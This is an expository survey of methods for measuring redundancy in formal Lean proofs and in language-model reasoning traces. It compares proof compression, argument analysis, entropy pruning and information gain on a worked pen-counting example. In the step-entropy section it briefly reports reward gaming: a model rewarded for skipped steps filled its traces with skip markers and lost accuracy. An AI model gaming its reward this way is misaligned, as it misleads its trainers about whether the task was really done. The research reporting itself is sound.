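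Only 2% of OpenAI's intermediate claims are dead, meaning that the proof never uses them, though Aryal says that many "do no work". Nearly all the redundancy comes from claims that a proof uses exactly once. Typically, one line states an equation and proves it by calling an arithmetic procedure, and the next line uses it. Naming the equation doesn't shorten the proof, but the theorem still depends on the equation. In mathlib, 74% of intermediate claims are used exactly once. They help to organize the proofs, and deleting their contents would break every one of those proofs.

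### Repetition that nobody named

Redundancy covers only claims that an author stated. An author can also waste space by writing out the same argument several times. To find such cases, Aryal's program eliminates every cut, looks for identical pieces in the result, and names each repeated piece if doing so makes the proof shorter overall. The realized share is the compression available from the author's own cuts, in their best layout, divided by the compression from this search.

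Mathlib realizes 73% of the available compression, and OpenAI's proofs realize 31%. OpenAI's percentage is lower because about three times as much compression is available in its proofs, 0.115 bits compared with 0.039 in mathlib. Its cuts could save slightly more than mathlib's, an average of 0.035 bits per proof compared with 0.029. OpenAI's proofs also contain much more repetition that no author has named.

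Much of that repetition comes from automation. When a proof calls a tactic (a command that builds part of a proof) such as *omega*, which settles statements about whole-number arithmetic, the tactic writes a detailed certificate into the proof. These certificates are repetitive, and authors can't name the pieces inside them. OpenAI's models call automation in 21% of their proofs, compared with 4% of mathlib's proofs. A fairer comparison uses only proofs without automation, where the realized share is 55% for OpenAI's models and 86% for mathlib. The gap in redundancy hardly changes when Aryal leaves out proofs with automation.

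Human-written proofs can contain a lot of repetition for the same reason. Mathlib's proof that the Cartan matrix of E₈ has determinant 1 takes 561,653 steps in cut-free form, and its author's layout does not reduce that number. A tactic produced the same pieces repeatedly, and naming them would reduce the proof to 21,052 steps.

Longer proofs might be harder to lay out well, so Aryal also compared proofs of similar cut-free size. Mathlib realized a larger share in every size group from 30 steps up. But the libraries overlap considerably. Even without automation, a random OpenAI project realizes a larger share than a random mathlib project 36% of the time.

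Averages in bits are also sensitive to a few extreme proofs. The mathlib total behind the 73% is only about 4,200 bits (0.029 × 143,448), so a single proof whose cut-free form is 2⁴⁵⁰ times its size would account for about a tenth of it. Comparisons between projects, and between proofs of similar size, are better evidence than the overall percentages because one extreme proof affects them less.

Aryal also checked the program against mathematical theorems. If a claim is not built from implications, eliminating it cannot create new cuts. At first, more than half of the mathlib proofs to which this applied seemed to violate it, because the program did not detect implications inside definitions or cuts hidden behind other substitutions. After several corrections, no violations remained in any collection.

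The samples have gaps that correcting the program cannot fill. The human research comparison uses 11 compiled projects from only two efforts. Some AI proofs were written for older versions of Lean, and 20% of the sphere-packing theorems and 11% of the Putnam ones no longer compiled. Long proofs failed more often, so the proofs that compiled tend to be shorter than those in the original set. The measures also cover only claims inside a single proof. When Aryal treated a project's separate lemmas as cuts too, the difference between OpenAI's library and mathlib was not statistically significant.

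### Deleting what a proof does not use

A SAT solver is a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. When there is none, it can record its reasoning as a refutation, a list of derived statements that ends in a contradiction. Many of these statements are not needed to reach the contradiction, and a trimming program such as DRAT-trim removes them. It works backwards from the contradiction, marking whatever each marked statement needs, just as one traces back from the answer in an argument graph. It then deletes everything unmarked.

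Take an argument like the one D'Agostino and Floridi analyse: P or Q; if P then R; if Q then R; therefore R. A solver proves it by adding "not R" and looking for a contradiction. Suppose it derives these statements in order:

1. P or R (from "P or Q" and "if Q then R")
2. not P (from "if P then R" and "not R")
3. not Q (from "if Q then R" and "not R")
4. Q (from "P or Q" and "not P")
5. a contradiction (from "Q" and "not Q")

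The trimmer works backwards from the contradiction and marks every statement except "P or R", which it deletes, leaving four derived statements. But "P or R" starts a shorter proof, with only three derived statements. Together with "if P then R" it gives R, which contradicts "not R". Trimming shows which statements this proof doesn't use, but a shorter proof of the same theorem may need them.

Deletion has also had little success with the largest recent formal proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude in November 2026, had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Volunteers tried to shrink it by deleting code that the final theorems never used. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that they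 could remove at most about 8% and that their trimmed version never compiled.

Deletion achieves more on short proofs taken directly from a model's search. *LEANPOLISH* (Bourigault, 2026) describes a program that edits working Lean proofs and has Lean check the result. The program deletes commands that do nothing and intermediate claims that no later line mentions. It also tries to replace each command that finishes part of a proof with a shorter one, and merges claims with nearly identical proofs. Deletions made up 51.6% of the accepted edits, and replacements with shorter commands made up 47.6%.

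In one pass, the program removed 19.7% of the tokens from proofs that the AI system Goedel-Prover-V2 had written for miniF2F, a set of competition problems. It removed only 0.27% from a sample of mathlib. Running it repeatedly until nothing changed raised the reduction on miniF2F to 27.5%, partly because one edit can leave an earlier claim unused. A single check can therefore underestimate how much of a proof is unused.

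Bourigault counts the tokens in the text that an author types, while Aryal measures the full proof that Lean builds from it. One measure can fall while the other rises. For example, replacing five lines of argument with the tactic *omega* shortens the text, but the tactic then supplies the reasoning that the text no longer shows, and its certificate may make the full proof longer.

### Savings that need a new idea

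Aryal's search for repetition finds only identical pieces, whereas mathematicians usually state a lemma in general form and apply it to different cases. Suppose that 0 has some property, and that n + 1 has it whenever n does. Proving that 100 has the property takes 100 applications of this rule. A shorter proof uses ten applications to prove the lemma that n + 10 has the property whenever n does, then applies the lemma ten times, for a total of 20. The search would miss this lemma because each of the original 100 applications concerns a different number, so no two are identical.

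Cut-introduction methods, developed by Stefan Hetzl and others, look for general lemmas of this kind. They reverse Gentzen's procedure, starting from a proof without cuts and finding claims that would shorten it. Nobody has yet used them to measure repetition across whole libraries. Bourigault's program does something similar on a small scale when it merges claims that differ only in a few terms, but these merges made up 0.8% of its edits and had no demonstrable effect on overall length.

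General claims may also be useful for reasons unrelated to length. In mathlib, proofs that reuse a claim of the form "if A then B" have less repetition to eliminate (0.50 to 0.59 bits) than proofs that reuse only simpler claims (0.74 bits). Aryal infers that authors state such claims for abstraction rather than compression.

The largest reductions come from rewriting whole proofs. Bourigault cites ProofOptimizer, a language model trained to do this, with reported reductions of 87.9% on miniF2F and 57.2% on Putnam problems. These aren't directly comparable with the 19.7% for Bourigault's program, because the proofs and averaging methods differ.

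Rao, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Par for the Proof*, gave a language model up to $3 per problem to shorten 60 Lean proofs and reduce the computation needed to check them. The model could test each attempt in Lean, and the proofs' total length fell from 85,453 tokens to 11,356. On 15 practice problems, a program that makes only local deletions and substitutions raised the average score from 33.3 to 43.7 out of 100, while the language model reached about 92. The score covers length, checking computation and compatibility.

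Anthropic's shortened proof of the Riemann hypothesis required new mathematics as well as compression. Luke Sernau, who led the work with Claude, said he expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplified it across the boundaries between files, and then repackaged it. This resembles eliminating cuts and then introducing better ones. But some parts needed completely different arguments, including one that made material related to Vandiver's conjecture unnecessary. According to Jay, the result has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original.

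The size of a proof can be a poor guide to how much it could be shortened, as one of Rao and colleagues' examples shows. A proof of a 1964 Putnam problem about overlapping sets took 294 lines and 1,754 tokens. The model recognized the problem as a case of a theorem already in mathlib and reduced the proof to 27 tokens. The library supplies most of the argument, so the 27 tokens would prove nothing without it. The old proof could have had no dead claims or repetition and still been 65 times as long. Aryal's measures compare a proof only with rearrangements of itself, so they would not have shown that a known theorem could replace nearly all of it.

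## Can proof compression be applied to reasoning in ordinary language?

Aryal's program can classify a claim as dead, linear or shared because Lean records every line that cites it. The pen trace contains no record of which lines cite a claim or which rule leads from 60 pens to 42, and the model left out the premise that Ana has no pens outside the boxes. Without fixed rules, even the length of an argument is uncertain. Reaching 42 takes two inferences if each is limited to one operation, but only one if an inference can include any arithmetic.

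Ordinary language also lacks a checker. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) tested models on axioms in a formal notation and on the same axioms in English, and notes that a program could no longer verify the derivation steps in the English versions. A language model can take the checker's place, but its verdicts depend on how it is asked. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) found that models often wrote proofs containing logical errors that they rejected when shown the same inference by itself.

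Finally, there is no exact test for whether two sentences express the same step. Aryal's search finds only identical pieces, so it would miss step 4 of the pen trace, because "sixty pens" and "60" are different strings. A looser search might treat 42 + 18 = 60 as a repetition of 60 − 18 = 42 and delete it, even though it checks the subtraction.

### Comparing a trace with the shortest proof

One remedy is to keep a formal system but make it very small. Arkoudas and Batzoglou have models write proofs in a language for propositional logic whose rules fit in a short prompt. A program checks each proof, tolerating slips of notation and reporting the first real error. Such a proof has an exact step count, but the count doesn't show how short the proof could have been, and it leaves out whatever the model wrote while looking for the proof.

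Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?*, keep ordinary language and restrict the problems instead. They generate arithmetic word problems from a logic program, a set of facts and rules from which a computer can derive further facts. Each fact has its own list of sentences that express it, and no sentence is on two lists. A program can therefore translate a model's solution back into facts, and two sentences are the same step exactly when they express the same fact. Because the researchers build each problem from its proof, they know the shortest proof and can show that it is the only one of that length. They define

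efficiency = statements in the shortest proof / statements in the model's proof

They then add surplus facts, which lead to true but useless conclusions. In one problem, the question is how many parrots Eddie has, and the surplus facts concern keys, packets and crayons. The shortest proof has ten statements, six given and four derived. Llama-3.1-8B got the right answer, but first worked out how many keys Rahel has, how many packets Winnah has and how many crayons Imogene has. Of the 18 statements in its solution, seven concern these objects and ten belong to the shortest proof.

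The remaining statement is that Edgar has 15 more parrots than Pieter. Most readers would find it helpful, but the logic program has a rule that can derive Edgar's total without it. Efficiency is 10/18 (56%) if this statement counts and 10/17 (59%) if it doesn't. The measure can penalize a solution for taking smaller steps than the rules require.

The next table gives efficiency for derived statements only, so a model is not penalized for merely repeating a surplus fact. It covers solutions that reach the right answer on problems with three groups of surplus facts.

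| Model | Surplus facts share nothing with the question | Same kind of object | Same person | Same object, similar name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% | 50.3% | 63.0% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.3% | 40.1% | 51.5% | 46.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 77.1% | 63.8% | 72.2% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.4% | 67.7% | 77.3% | 67.8% |

The last two models didn't keep to the required sentences, so the program matched only their arithmetic. All four models are now old. DeepSeek-R1 answered 97.6% of these problems correctly, but when the surplus facts mentioned the object in question, roughly a third of what it derived was unnecessary. The pattern across columns suggests that models use shared words to judge relevance, which is sensible but can easily mislead them.

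Opedal and colleagues deliberately don't measure wordiness, and they count a repeated statement only once, although models often repeated themselves. If we translated the pen trace by hand into their logic program, the shortest proof would have five statements: 5 boxes, 12 pens in each, 60 pens, 18 given away, 42 left. The trace contains all five. The program can't express the remark about divisibility, and bare arithmetic, such as the check, doesn't count as a statement. The trace would therefore score 5/5, or 100%, despite its two restatements and its circular reasoning. The measure detects useless deductions from surplus facts, and the pen problem has no surplus facts.

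Comparing a trace with the shortest proof also treats all search as waste, even though someone reading the parrot problem for the first time doesn't know that the keys won't matter. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (Opedal, Re and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the proof from the search that finds it. A\* is a classic search method that always examines the statement with the lowest sum of its proof size so far and its estimated distance from the goal. If the estimates meet a consistency condition, no method with the same information can find the proof by examining fewer statements. The number of statements A\* examines is a fairer standard for a trace that includes search, and it can be far larger than the number of steps in the shortest proof.

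The researchers trained small Llama models first on records of A\* searches and then with rewards. On a set of logic puzzles, a model with three billion parameters went from almost no correct proofs to as many as 93.5%, with efficiency of up to 97.5%. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, given only examples in its prompt, reached 79.6% correct proofs and 94.3% efficiency. Rewarding correctness alone gave the highest accuracy, while rewards based on A\* improved efficiency but lowered accuracy somewhat. On a second dataset, where there was more to search, the model solved more new problems if its training searches had used imperfect estimates of the distance to the goal. Imperfect estimates lead a search into more dead ends, so training on dead ends may be useful even though finished proofs don't contain them.

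### The shortest path through a trace

Most questions don't come with a known shortest proof, so *CoTJudger* looks for the shortest adequate argument within the trace. It first splits the trace at line breaks or blank lines. GPT-5 then corrects the split, labels each step's function and finds the steps that state an answer. GPT-5 also judges whether each answer is right, except in programming tasks, where *CoTJudger* runs the code.

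The program then draws an arrow from each step to the next, leaving out steps labeled irrelevant. Steps that repeat each other become a single point. Extra arrows let a path skip certain passages:

- If a step corrects an earlier one, a path can jump from just before the error to the correction.
- If a step tries another approach, a path can jump from just before the old approach to the new one.
- If a step checks an earlier one and confirms it, a path can skip the check.
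- If the check fails, a path can skip everything from the faulty step through the check.

The program lists all paths from the start to a correct answer, shortest first. GPT-5 reads them in that order until it finds one whose steps are enough to give the answer. The redundancy ratio is the share of steps not on this path.

For the pen trace, the path would probably consist of steps 1, 2 and 5, for a redundancy ratio of 5/8, or 62.5%. It ends at step 5 because that step already gives the correct answer. Step 4 shares a point with step 2, so the path can go straight from the multiplication to the subtraction. Step 1 only repeats the question, but it stays because no rule allows the path to skip it.

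This happens because the basic arrows record the order of the steps, while the arrows in an argument graph record which steps support which. If GPT-5 labels an unused step as an inference, usually no arrow bypasses it, so it counts as essential. GPT-5 tests whether a path is sufficient but never whether each step on it is necessary. But an arrow always bypasses a successful check, so such checks are redundant by assumption.

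The researchers ran 21 models on 896 questions about math, science, programming and general reasoning. The table shows averages for six of the models. Tokens per step is the second column divided by the third.

| Model | Tokens | Steps | Tokens per step | Steps on shortest path | Redundancy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4,160 | 10.7 | 389 | 7.0 | 0.333 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,080 | 21.5 | 50 | 9.1 | 0.336 |
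| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 451 | 21.8 | 21 | 11.9 | 0.368 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,794 | 45.9 | 39 | 10.3 | 0.580 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4,313 | 149.8 | 29 | 12.4 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3-Max | 6,955 | 181.2 | 38 | 46.8 | 0.865 |

Apart from Qwen3-Max, all 21 models have shortest paths of 7 to 13 steps on average, while their traces range from 11 to 303 steps. Almost all the variation in length therefore comes from steps outside the shortest path. But a low ratio can also come from large steps. Gemini 3 Pro has 389 tokens per step, compared with 29 for DeepSeek-R1. Either its steps are very large and could contain a lot of repetition, or the token count includes reasoning that the visible trace only summarizes. In either case, its ratio of 0.333 isn't comparable with DeepSeek-R1's 0.780.

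In the paper's worked example, the steps off the path fall into four types: reflection or correction, repetition or clarification, wordiness, and exploration of other approaches. Repetition or clarification accounts for 10% to 20% of steps in every subject. A separate classification covers what a model does after it first states an answer. The model may confirm or abandon a right answer, correct a wrong one, or replace a wrong one with another wrong answer.

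When a model reaches a right answer and then abandons it, the shortest path can leave out steps that affected its final answer. One question asks for a humorous edit of the film title "rain man". A small model chose "ruin man", which was correct, but kept deliberating and answered "rain men". A shortest path can end at "ruin man", so the later deliberation counts as redundant even though it determined the model's answer.

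To validate the method, the researchers ran it three times on 2,688 traces, and each stage's results were at least 92% consistent. They also had GPT-5 rewrite each shortest path as smooth text, without the final answer, and gave the text to the model that had written the trace. The model reached its original answer 95.1% of the time. Neither test shows whether people would pick the same steps. The researchers also suspect that repetition in the middle of a trace helps a model keep track of the problem, and that cutting it would hurt.

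### Removing what the model could predict

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, need neither a known proof nor a graph. They assume that a step adds little if the model was certain what to write. Before each token, a model assigns a probability p(w) to every token w in its vocabulary. The entropy at that point, in bits, is

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

A token's entropy is 0 if one token is certain and 1 if two tokens are equally likely. Step entropy is the sum of the entropies of all the tokens in a step. Li and colleagues split traces at blank lines, replace the lowest-entropy 80% of steps with skip markers, and have the model write only the final answer from what remains.

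They justify this with a theorem that the information a step carries about the answer, given all the other steps, is never more than the step's entropy. The theorem is correct, but it brings back the scandal of deduction. If a model is sure to write 5 × 12 = 60, the multiplication has almost no entropy and so, by this measure, almost no information, even though the subtraction needs the 60. In the same way, the classical theory gives every valid inference 0 bits.

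The theorem also guarantees little when many steps are removed at once, because the limit for a group is the sum of its steps' entropies. Answers in the AIME, a high-school math competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which take fewer than 10 bits to specify. If 80 removed steps had an entropy of 1 bit each, the limit would be 80 bits, so the theorem would not rule out that they contained all the information about the answer.

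Whether steps can be removed safely therefore has to be tested. On 50 math problems, a DeepSeek-R1 model with seven billion parameters kept its accuracy until more than 80% of the low-entropy steps were removed. On MATH-500, another math test, accuracy stayed at 88.2% with 29.7% fewer tokens. Results on the AIME were worse. On the 30 problems from 2024, the same model fell from 63.3% to 56.7%, a loss of two problems, while using 36.3% fewer tokens. QwQ-32B fell from 79.1% to 74.1% and used 55.1% fewer. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 79.3% to 81.5%, but it may have solved one problem fewer, because these percentages match 23 out of 29 and 22 out of 27.

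Removing 80% of the steps reduced the token count by only 29.7% on MATH-500, so the remaining steps were, on average, roughly nine times as long as the removed ones. Summing entropy over tokens favors this result because short steps have fewer tokens to add and so tend to get lower totals. Li and colleagues acknowledge this bias and define a version that divides by length, but the pruning procedure they describe uses the sum.

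The same bias affects Li and colleagues' comparison with random removal, where accuracy began to fall once 40% of the steps were gone. Random steps are of average length, so 40% of them contain about 40% of the tokens. They report the same reduction in tokens from removing 80% of the low-entropy steps. Both methods therefore began to reduce accuracy after removing about the same share of tokens. A test that removed the shortest steps would show whether choosing steps by entropy works better than choosing them by length.

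Unchanged accuracy also means little if the model scores almost as well without the trace. QwQ-32B solved 94.1% of a set of grade-school problems with its full trace and 93.9% with none, so no method of choosing which steps to remove could have lowered its accuracy much. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 62.1% without a trace. The full trace added about 17 points, and removing the predictable steps lost about 5 of them.

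The experiment has another limitation, which also applies to the 95.1% in *CoTJudger*. The model wrote the surviving steps after the removed ones, so they may contain the removed results. If we delete step 2 from the pen trace, step 5 still reads 60 − 18 = 42. The test shows that a sentence can be removed from the finished trace, but the model may have needed it to write the rest.

Li and colleagues partly answered this objection by training the seven-billion-parameter model to write shortened traces itself. It used 35% to 57% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell by about 3 points on MATH-500 and 6 on the 2024 AIME. The reward had to be designed carefully, because when it was given only for correct answers and a high share of skipped steps, the model wrote longer traces full of markers, and its accuracy on MATH-500 dropped to 51%.

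A step can also be surprising without adding anything to the argument. The model could have made many other remarks in place of "60 is divisible by 4" (step 3). If eight remarks were equally likely, choosing one would contribute 3 bits, far more than a multiplication the model is sure of (step 2). Pruning by entropy would then delete the multiplication and keep the remark. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression*, found a similar mismatch for single tokens. Many of the highest-entropy tokens were connectors such as "therefore" and "thus", and training that made them more frequent also made traces longer. A model may be uncertain at such a point because it is choosing what to do next, but the connector itself adds nothing to the argument.

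### Two sets of verdicts on the pen trace

The methods above only approximate proof compression. The pen trace is simple enough that we can apply proof compression directly, treating each step as a line of a formal proof, and compare the results with those of argument analysis.

| Step | Argument analysis | Compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 5 boxes with 12 pens in each | restates the question | delete: the premise is already available |
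| 2. 5 × 12 = 60 | needed: the subtraction rests on it | linear cut: move it into step 5 |
| 3. 60 is divisible by 4 | unused | dead: delete |
| 4. "sixty pens" | restates step 2 | delete: a second name for the same result saves nothing |
| 5. 60 − 18 = 42 | needed: it establishes the answer | keep, as (5 × 12) − 18 = 42 |
| 6. Check: 42 + 18 = 60 | not needed for the answer, but answers a doubt about step 5 | dead: delete |
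| 7. 42 are left, so 42 are left | circular | delete: step 5 has already proved it |
| 8. The answer is 42 | needed: it answers the question | delete: it repeats step 5 |

Both approaches reject step 3 because nothing depends on it. They give different results for step 2 because compression measures whether a separate line saves space, while argument analysis checks whether the claim supports the conclusion. The multiplication is still part of the proof even without its own line, and a model may need that line as a written partial result. Saving no space is therefore a poor reason to call a step non-contributing.

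The disagreement over step 6 arises because the step checks a subtraction that the model may have got wrong. A formal proof doesn't need such a check, because the computer has already verified every line. Suppose the model gets the subtraction wrong in one problem out of 20, and the check always catches the error. In the other 19 traces the check changes nothing, so compression deletes it. A model that learned from those shortened traces to leave out the check would get an additional 5% of its problems wrong.

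Step 7 fails under both proof compression and argument analysis, but only argument analysis identifies the fault, which is circularity. In proof compression, "42 are left, so 42 are left" counts as a valid inference that wastes a line. If step 5 were missing, Lean would reject the proof because nothing established the 42. Ordinary language has no such checker, so a reader who only looked for text to shorten might cut one half of the circular argument and leave the other half stated as fact.

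Argument analysis is thus better for deciding whether to believe an answer, because it shows which claims the answer rests on and where an error would matter. Compression is better for estimating how much shorter the same argument could be, and for finding repetition that is hard to notice in a long trace. Someone who wants to shorten a trace without weakening the argument should delete only the steps that both methods mark as removable. In the pen trace, these are steps 1, 3, 4 and 7, which comprise the two restatements, the idle remark and the circular step.

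## How much does a step tell a reader about the answer?

Argument analysis and proof compression sort the steps of the pen trace into those to keep and those to delete, but neither puts a size on what a step contributes. Information gain does, by measuring how much a step raises the probability that a particular reader gives to the correct answer. For a question q, a correct answer y and steps s₁, s₂, …, the gain of step i is

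log₂ p(y | q, s₁, …, sᵢ) − log₂ p(y | q, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

where p is the reader's probability. An efficient code spends about −log₂ p bits on a message of probability p, because it gives likely messages short codes. The gain of a step is therefore the number of bits it saves in telling the reader the answer.

Suppose the reader is a small language model with the following hypothetical probabilities for 42.

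| What the reader has seen | Probability of 42 | Bits needed to state 42 | Gain of the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| the question only | 0.30 | 1.737 | |
| step 1 (5 boxes of 12) | 0.30 | 1.737 | 0 |
| step 2 (5 × 12 = 60) | 0.80 | 0.322 | 1.415 |
| step 3 (60 is divisible by 4) | 0.80 | 0.322 | 0 |
| step 4 (sixty pens) | 0.82 | 0.286 | 0.036 |
| step 5 (60 − 18 = 42) | 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.272 |

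The repeated question and the idle remark correctly score 0. But step 4, which only restates step 2, scores above 0 because seeing the 60 twice makes this reader slightly more confident in it. The subtraction produces the answer but scores only about a fifth as high as the multiplication, because this reader can almost do the subtraction unaided once it has the 60. A reader that found subtraction harder than multiplication would reverse the ranking. The check, the circular step and the final statement can together add at most the remaining 0.014 bits.

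The order of the steps matters too. Without step 2, step 4 would be the first to supply the 60 and would gain about 1.4 bits.

A stronger reader might give 42 a probability of 0.99 from the question alone. The whole trace could then add at most 0.014 bits of information about the answer, and every step would look like padding. As in the scandal of deduction, the gain is exactly zero for a reader with unlimited computation.

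### Information for a limited reader

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines usable information relative to the reader's computational limits. Its motivating example is an opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, meaning that a reader with unlimited computing power could learn a lot about the plans from them. But a reader who can't break the code learns nothing about the plans.

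Let V be the set of predictors available to the reader, for example all language models of a certain size. The V-entropy of an answer Y given a text X, written H_V(Y | X), is the lowest average of −log₂ p(Y | X) that any predictor in V can achieve. V-information is the amount by which the text lowers it:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals mutual information. With a smaller V, processing a text can increase the information that the predictors in V can get from it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of decryption, which makes a message more informative to an ordinary reader. Stating the product of 5 and 12 also adds information for a reader who can't multiply them at a glance. Describing the reader by a set of predictors also works for arithmetic and ordinary prose, unlike D'Agostino and Floridi's limit on depth.

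V-information is an average over many problems, and it can't be negative as long as the reader is free to ignore the text. The table uses the pointwise version, which scores one step of one trace and can be negative. If step 2 had said 5 × 12 = 50, the reader's probability for 42 might have dropped from 0.30 to 0.05, a gain of −2.6 bits. (The step entropy that Li and colleagues use for pruning is a different quantity, since it measures uncertainty about the words of the step.)

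### Finding the step that went wrong

Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, use information gain to locate errors. They treat a solution as a sequence of basic operations, such as an addition followed by a multiplication. They assume that when a model reaches an operation it has not learned, whatever it does instead carries no information about the correct path. Under this assumption, they prove that no later step has any gain, so the first step without gain is where the model went wrong.

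The assumption is strong. If a model writes 5 × 12 = 50 and ends with 32, a reader who notices the error still has good evidence that the correct answer is 42.

Ton and colleagues estimate the gain by training a second model, the supervisor, to predict the correct final answer from the trace up to any given step. The gain of a step is the drop in the supervisor's prediction error when that step is added to its input. Their theory equates this gain with the mutual information an ideal reader would calculate, which can't be negative. But an ideal reader would know the answer to a math problem from the question alone, so every gain would be zero. The supervisor's gains are positive because its abilities are limited, so in practice the method measures something closer to V-information.

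Information gain has been compared with two methods that rely on whether the model's final answer is right. An outcome reward model predicts from a partial trace whether the model will reach the right answer, and a step is suspect if that prediction drops sharply after it. Math-Shepherd has a model finish the trace several times from each step and counts how often it gets the answer right.

The outcome reward model and Math-Shepherd can both flag the wrong step when an error is predictable in advance. In one test, Ton and colleagues simulated a model that applies five operations to a list of five integers and gets the third wrong exactly when the second gives certain results. The outcome reward model could already predict the failure after the second operation, so it flagged that one. Math-Shepherd's completions failed wherever they started, so it flagged every step. For school math problems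 from the dataset GSM8K, the researchers had GPT-4 write solutions in which every multiplication was wrong and every subtraction was right. They selected the solutions so that subtraction appeared only in those with wrong answers. The outcome reward model then flagged subtraction as well as multiplication.

The third test below uses PRM800K, a dataset in which people labeled the steps of GPT-4's solutions to competition problems as positive, neutral or negative.

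| Test | Method | Accuracy | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated model | information gain | 96% | 98% | 6% |
| | outcome reward model | 77% | 98% | 54% |
| | Math-Shepherd | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| GSM8K, planted errors | information gain | 72% | 95% | 62% |
| | outcome reward model | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| PRM800K | information gain | 74% | 84% | 37% |
| | outcome reward model | 69% | 55% | 18% |

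Information gain is the most accurate method on every test, but its lead shrinks to five points on PRM800K, the only one of these tests with naturally occurring errors. The GSM8K result also shows how much an average can mislead. Subtraction had the highest average gain of the four operations, 1.06 compared with 0.026 for multiplication, yet the method flagged 62% of the individual subtractions as wrong.

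A low gain has more than one possible cause. In another test, Llama-3-8B calculated 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y for large numbers, and was right 80%, 98% and 42% of the time. The gains were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027. Ton and colleagues attribute the low third value to the model's addition errors. But the gain would also be low if the supervisor had learned to add the first two results itself, because even a correct third step would then give it little new information.

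The neutral steps in PRM800K are the most relevant to finding padding, since that label includes steps that are technically valid but poor. The average gain was −0.011 for neutral steps, 0.168 for positive steps and 0.058 for negative ones, so a wrong step helped the supervisor more, on average, than a neutral one. Ton and colleagues left out the neutral steps when they tested individual steps, so the 74% accuracy applies only to distinguishing right steps from wrong ones.

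### Repetition and irrelevance

An earlier paper, *ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023), tested information gain directly on useless steps. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, T5-large, as the reader, and measured gain toward the answer that the trace gives, right or wrong. They inserted one useless sentence into each of a set of human-written chains of reasoning, then compared information gain with ROSCOE, an older collection of measures based largely on similarity between texts. The scores are correlations with the presence of an inserted sentence, where 1 is perfect.

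| Planted sentence | Information gain | Best ROSCOE measure |
|---|---|---|
| word-for-word repetition | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| paraphrase of a step | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| irrelevant sentence | 0.67 | 0.54 |

Comparing texts finds exact copies better than information gain does, but information gain is better at finding irrelevant sentences. The two methods perform similarly on paraphrases.

Small positive scores like the one for step 4 in the pen trace are common. Prasad and colleagues found a positive gain at every step in 36.4% of the chains with a planted repetition, compared with 72.7% of the original chains. In that 36.4%, even the repeated sentence raised the reader's confidence. A rule that rejected any step without a gain would therefore miss over a third of the repetitions and reject a step in more than a quarter of the good chains. Some good steps may produce no gain until the next step uses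 them. When the researchers scored steps in pairs, 87.7% of the original chains had positive gains throughout, but so did 69.4% of the chains with a repetition.

Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, try to separate these cases. Their method, SLIDER, divides what two pieces of text reveal about the answer into four parts:

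- redundant information, which both contain
- unique information in the first
- unique information in the second
- synergistic information, which neither contains alone

If the answer is 3x + 2y, a step that gives 3x and a step that gives 2y are mostly synergistic, because neither step alone determines the sum.

The information gain of the second text is its unique information plus the synergy, and excludes redundant information. An ideal measure of gain therefore gives zero both to a repetition and to a remark that Ana likes blue ink. The decomposition distinguishes them because the repetition shares a lot of information about the answer with the earlier text, while the remark shares none.

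Halder and colleagues compare each step with everything before it and calculate

repetition index = redundant − η × max(unique to the step, synergistic)

where η is a constant of at least 1. A positive index marks the step as repetitive. They prove that the index is positive whenever everything the step reveals about the answer is already in the earlier text. That fits step 4, but it also fits step 3, which mentions the 60, and the check, which mentions the 42. In fact, they deliberately count a different route to the same conclusion as repetition. The index can't distinguish a second, independent reason from the first reason written twice.

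The decomposition needs probabilities, which can't be estimated from a single problem with one answer. SLIDER therefore has a language model rewrite each problem and its trace up to 50 times with different numbers. A program converts the earlier steps, the current step and the answer into numerical summaries of their meaning, sorts each of the three into ten clusters, and counts which clusters occur together. There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible combinations and only about 50 examples, so the estimates must be rough.

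On the redundancy portion of PRMBench, the index classified 61.91% of steps correctly, compared with 48.38% for information gain and 51.60% for textual similarity. Guessing would score 50% if redundant and useful steps were equally common in the test. The index is more accurate than the other two measures, but still too inaccurate to trust on a single step.

Halder and colleagues also counted the repetitive steps in each trace and found that the count rises with trace length, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 for three models on GSM8K. This is weak evidence, because a longer trace has more chances to contain repetitive steps even if the proportion of them stays the same. They then trained a model on sets of traces with different average counts. Training on sets with lower counts led to shorter output with similar accuracy, but choosing shorter traces might have done the same.

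### Rewarding steps for information

Information gain is attractive for training because it needs no human labels for individual steps. According to *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, only 4% of steps raise the probability of the correct answer by more than 0.5, and the share is lower in longer traces. That paper cuts traces into steps by token length and uses probability instead of log probability, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as 0.01, although it is a gain of one bit.

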